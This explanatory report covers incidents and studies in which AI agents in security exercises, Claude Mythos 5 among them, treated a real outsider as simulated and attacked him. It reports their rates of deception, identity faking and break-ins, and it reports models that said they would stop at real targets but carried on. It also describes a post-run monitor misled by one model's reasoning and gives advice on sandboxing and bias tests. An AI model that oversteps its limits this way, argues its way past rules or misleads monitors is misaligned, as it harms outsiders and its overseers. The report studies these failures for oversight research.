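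In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the stranger was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

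Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said this would harm real people. For some of them, the result depended on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the stranger was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Still, a developer who only questioned these models would judge them too favorably.

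### How often it happens

Anthropic and AISI each built simulated exercises to see how widespread the behavior was. Anthropic counted runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving someone or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues counted runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

| Model | Any severely harmful act (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver harmful code (AISI) |
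|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both columns, but the newer models have high rates in Anthropic's column and low rates in the other, partly because Anthropic counted less serious acts. Anthropic warns that its rates are probably too high, because the AI model running each exercise tried to provoke bad behavior. It also warns that nobody knows how often real work presents a model with an impossible task and unclear limits. The ranking of Mythos 5 is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of AISI's runs, so the problem isn't confined to one company.

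In both sets of exercises, models sometimes suspected that the situation was fake, which makes the results harder to interpret. Whenever a model in Anthropic's exercises did something severely harmful, it had written that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake, and it was right. That makes the act less worrying, but it still matters as a sign of what the model might do elsewhere, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing on the real internet. A model may also behave better than usual when it suspects that its conduct is being tested. The newer Claude models voiced this suspicion much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of AISI's runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

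### The checks that people left out

The models' failures don't excuse the missing safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had confirmed that the exercises were sealed off from the internet, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to notice that they weren't. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had harmed outsiders, or about one in 23,500. Checking the connection before every run would be worthwhile only if a break-in did at least 23,500 times as much harm as one check took in effort. But many runs use the same setup, so one check can protect thousands.

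Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to check the network before every evaluation and to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents whose target is missing tend to look elsewhere. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, but a model that finds the claim false may doubt everything else it sees.

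Automatic monitors can catch what the model and the testers miss, but a biased investigator may mislead them too. One of Anthropic's monitors checks records after a run for sabotage and recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor detected the research model's harm only because that model eventually wrote about it. A developer would do best to run the monitor both with and without the model's reasoning. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior in all the incidents Anthropic tested.

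Anthropic was also investigating its own products, and its first conclusion was the one more comfortable for the company. It has since agreed to give METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early December 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a METR review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they describe it as fairly lightweight and based it solely on an internal Anthropic report from August.

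### Testing for a favored answer

Investigating protects no one if the investigator will reach the same conclusion whatever they find. A test that recorded only whether an agent investigated would have scored the research model highly, even though that model, like Opus 4.7, broke into an outsider's system.

Anthropic's comparison of a model mid-task with a fresh copy is a better test. Both see the same evidence, so a large gap between their readings of it must come from the context. Editing the evidence tests the next stage, whether a change in belief changes what the model does. Mythos 5 failed both tests, while Opus 4.7 passed the second when the evidence concerned permission.

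Testers can also check whether a model's mistakes favor one conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the stranger in AISI's case. All 15 supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. A careless but fair reasoner would make some mistakes in each direction. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the stranger was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file, so it should not have changed the model's credence.

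Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning" in favor of finishing the task. But a model that had learned in training to assume everything was simulated would make the same mistakes. Testers could separate the two explanations by reversing the incentive: give the model a task that it may finish only if a system is real, such as sending a customer's order to a working warehouse, and then show it signs that the warehouse is fake. If the model finds poor reasons to call the warehouse real, the incentive to finish the task is driving its reasoning. If it still leans towards calling the warehouse simulated, the habit probably comes from training.

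An AI agent that decides in advance how to respond to each result, as Jill could, also needs someone else to hold it to the plan. When researchers asked the research model to suppose that its target was certainly real, it said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed. In 210 of those answers it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. A rule to stop at real targets therefore needs someone else to decide which targets are real, and they should see the evidence without the agent's commentary.
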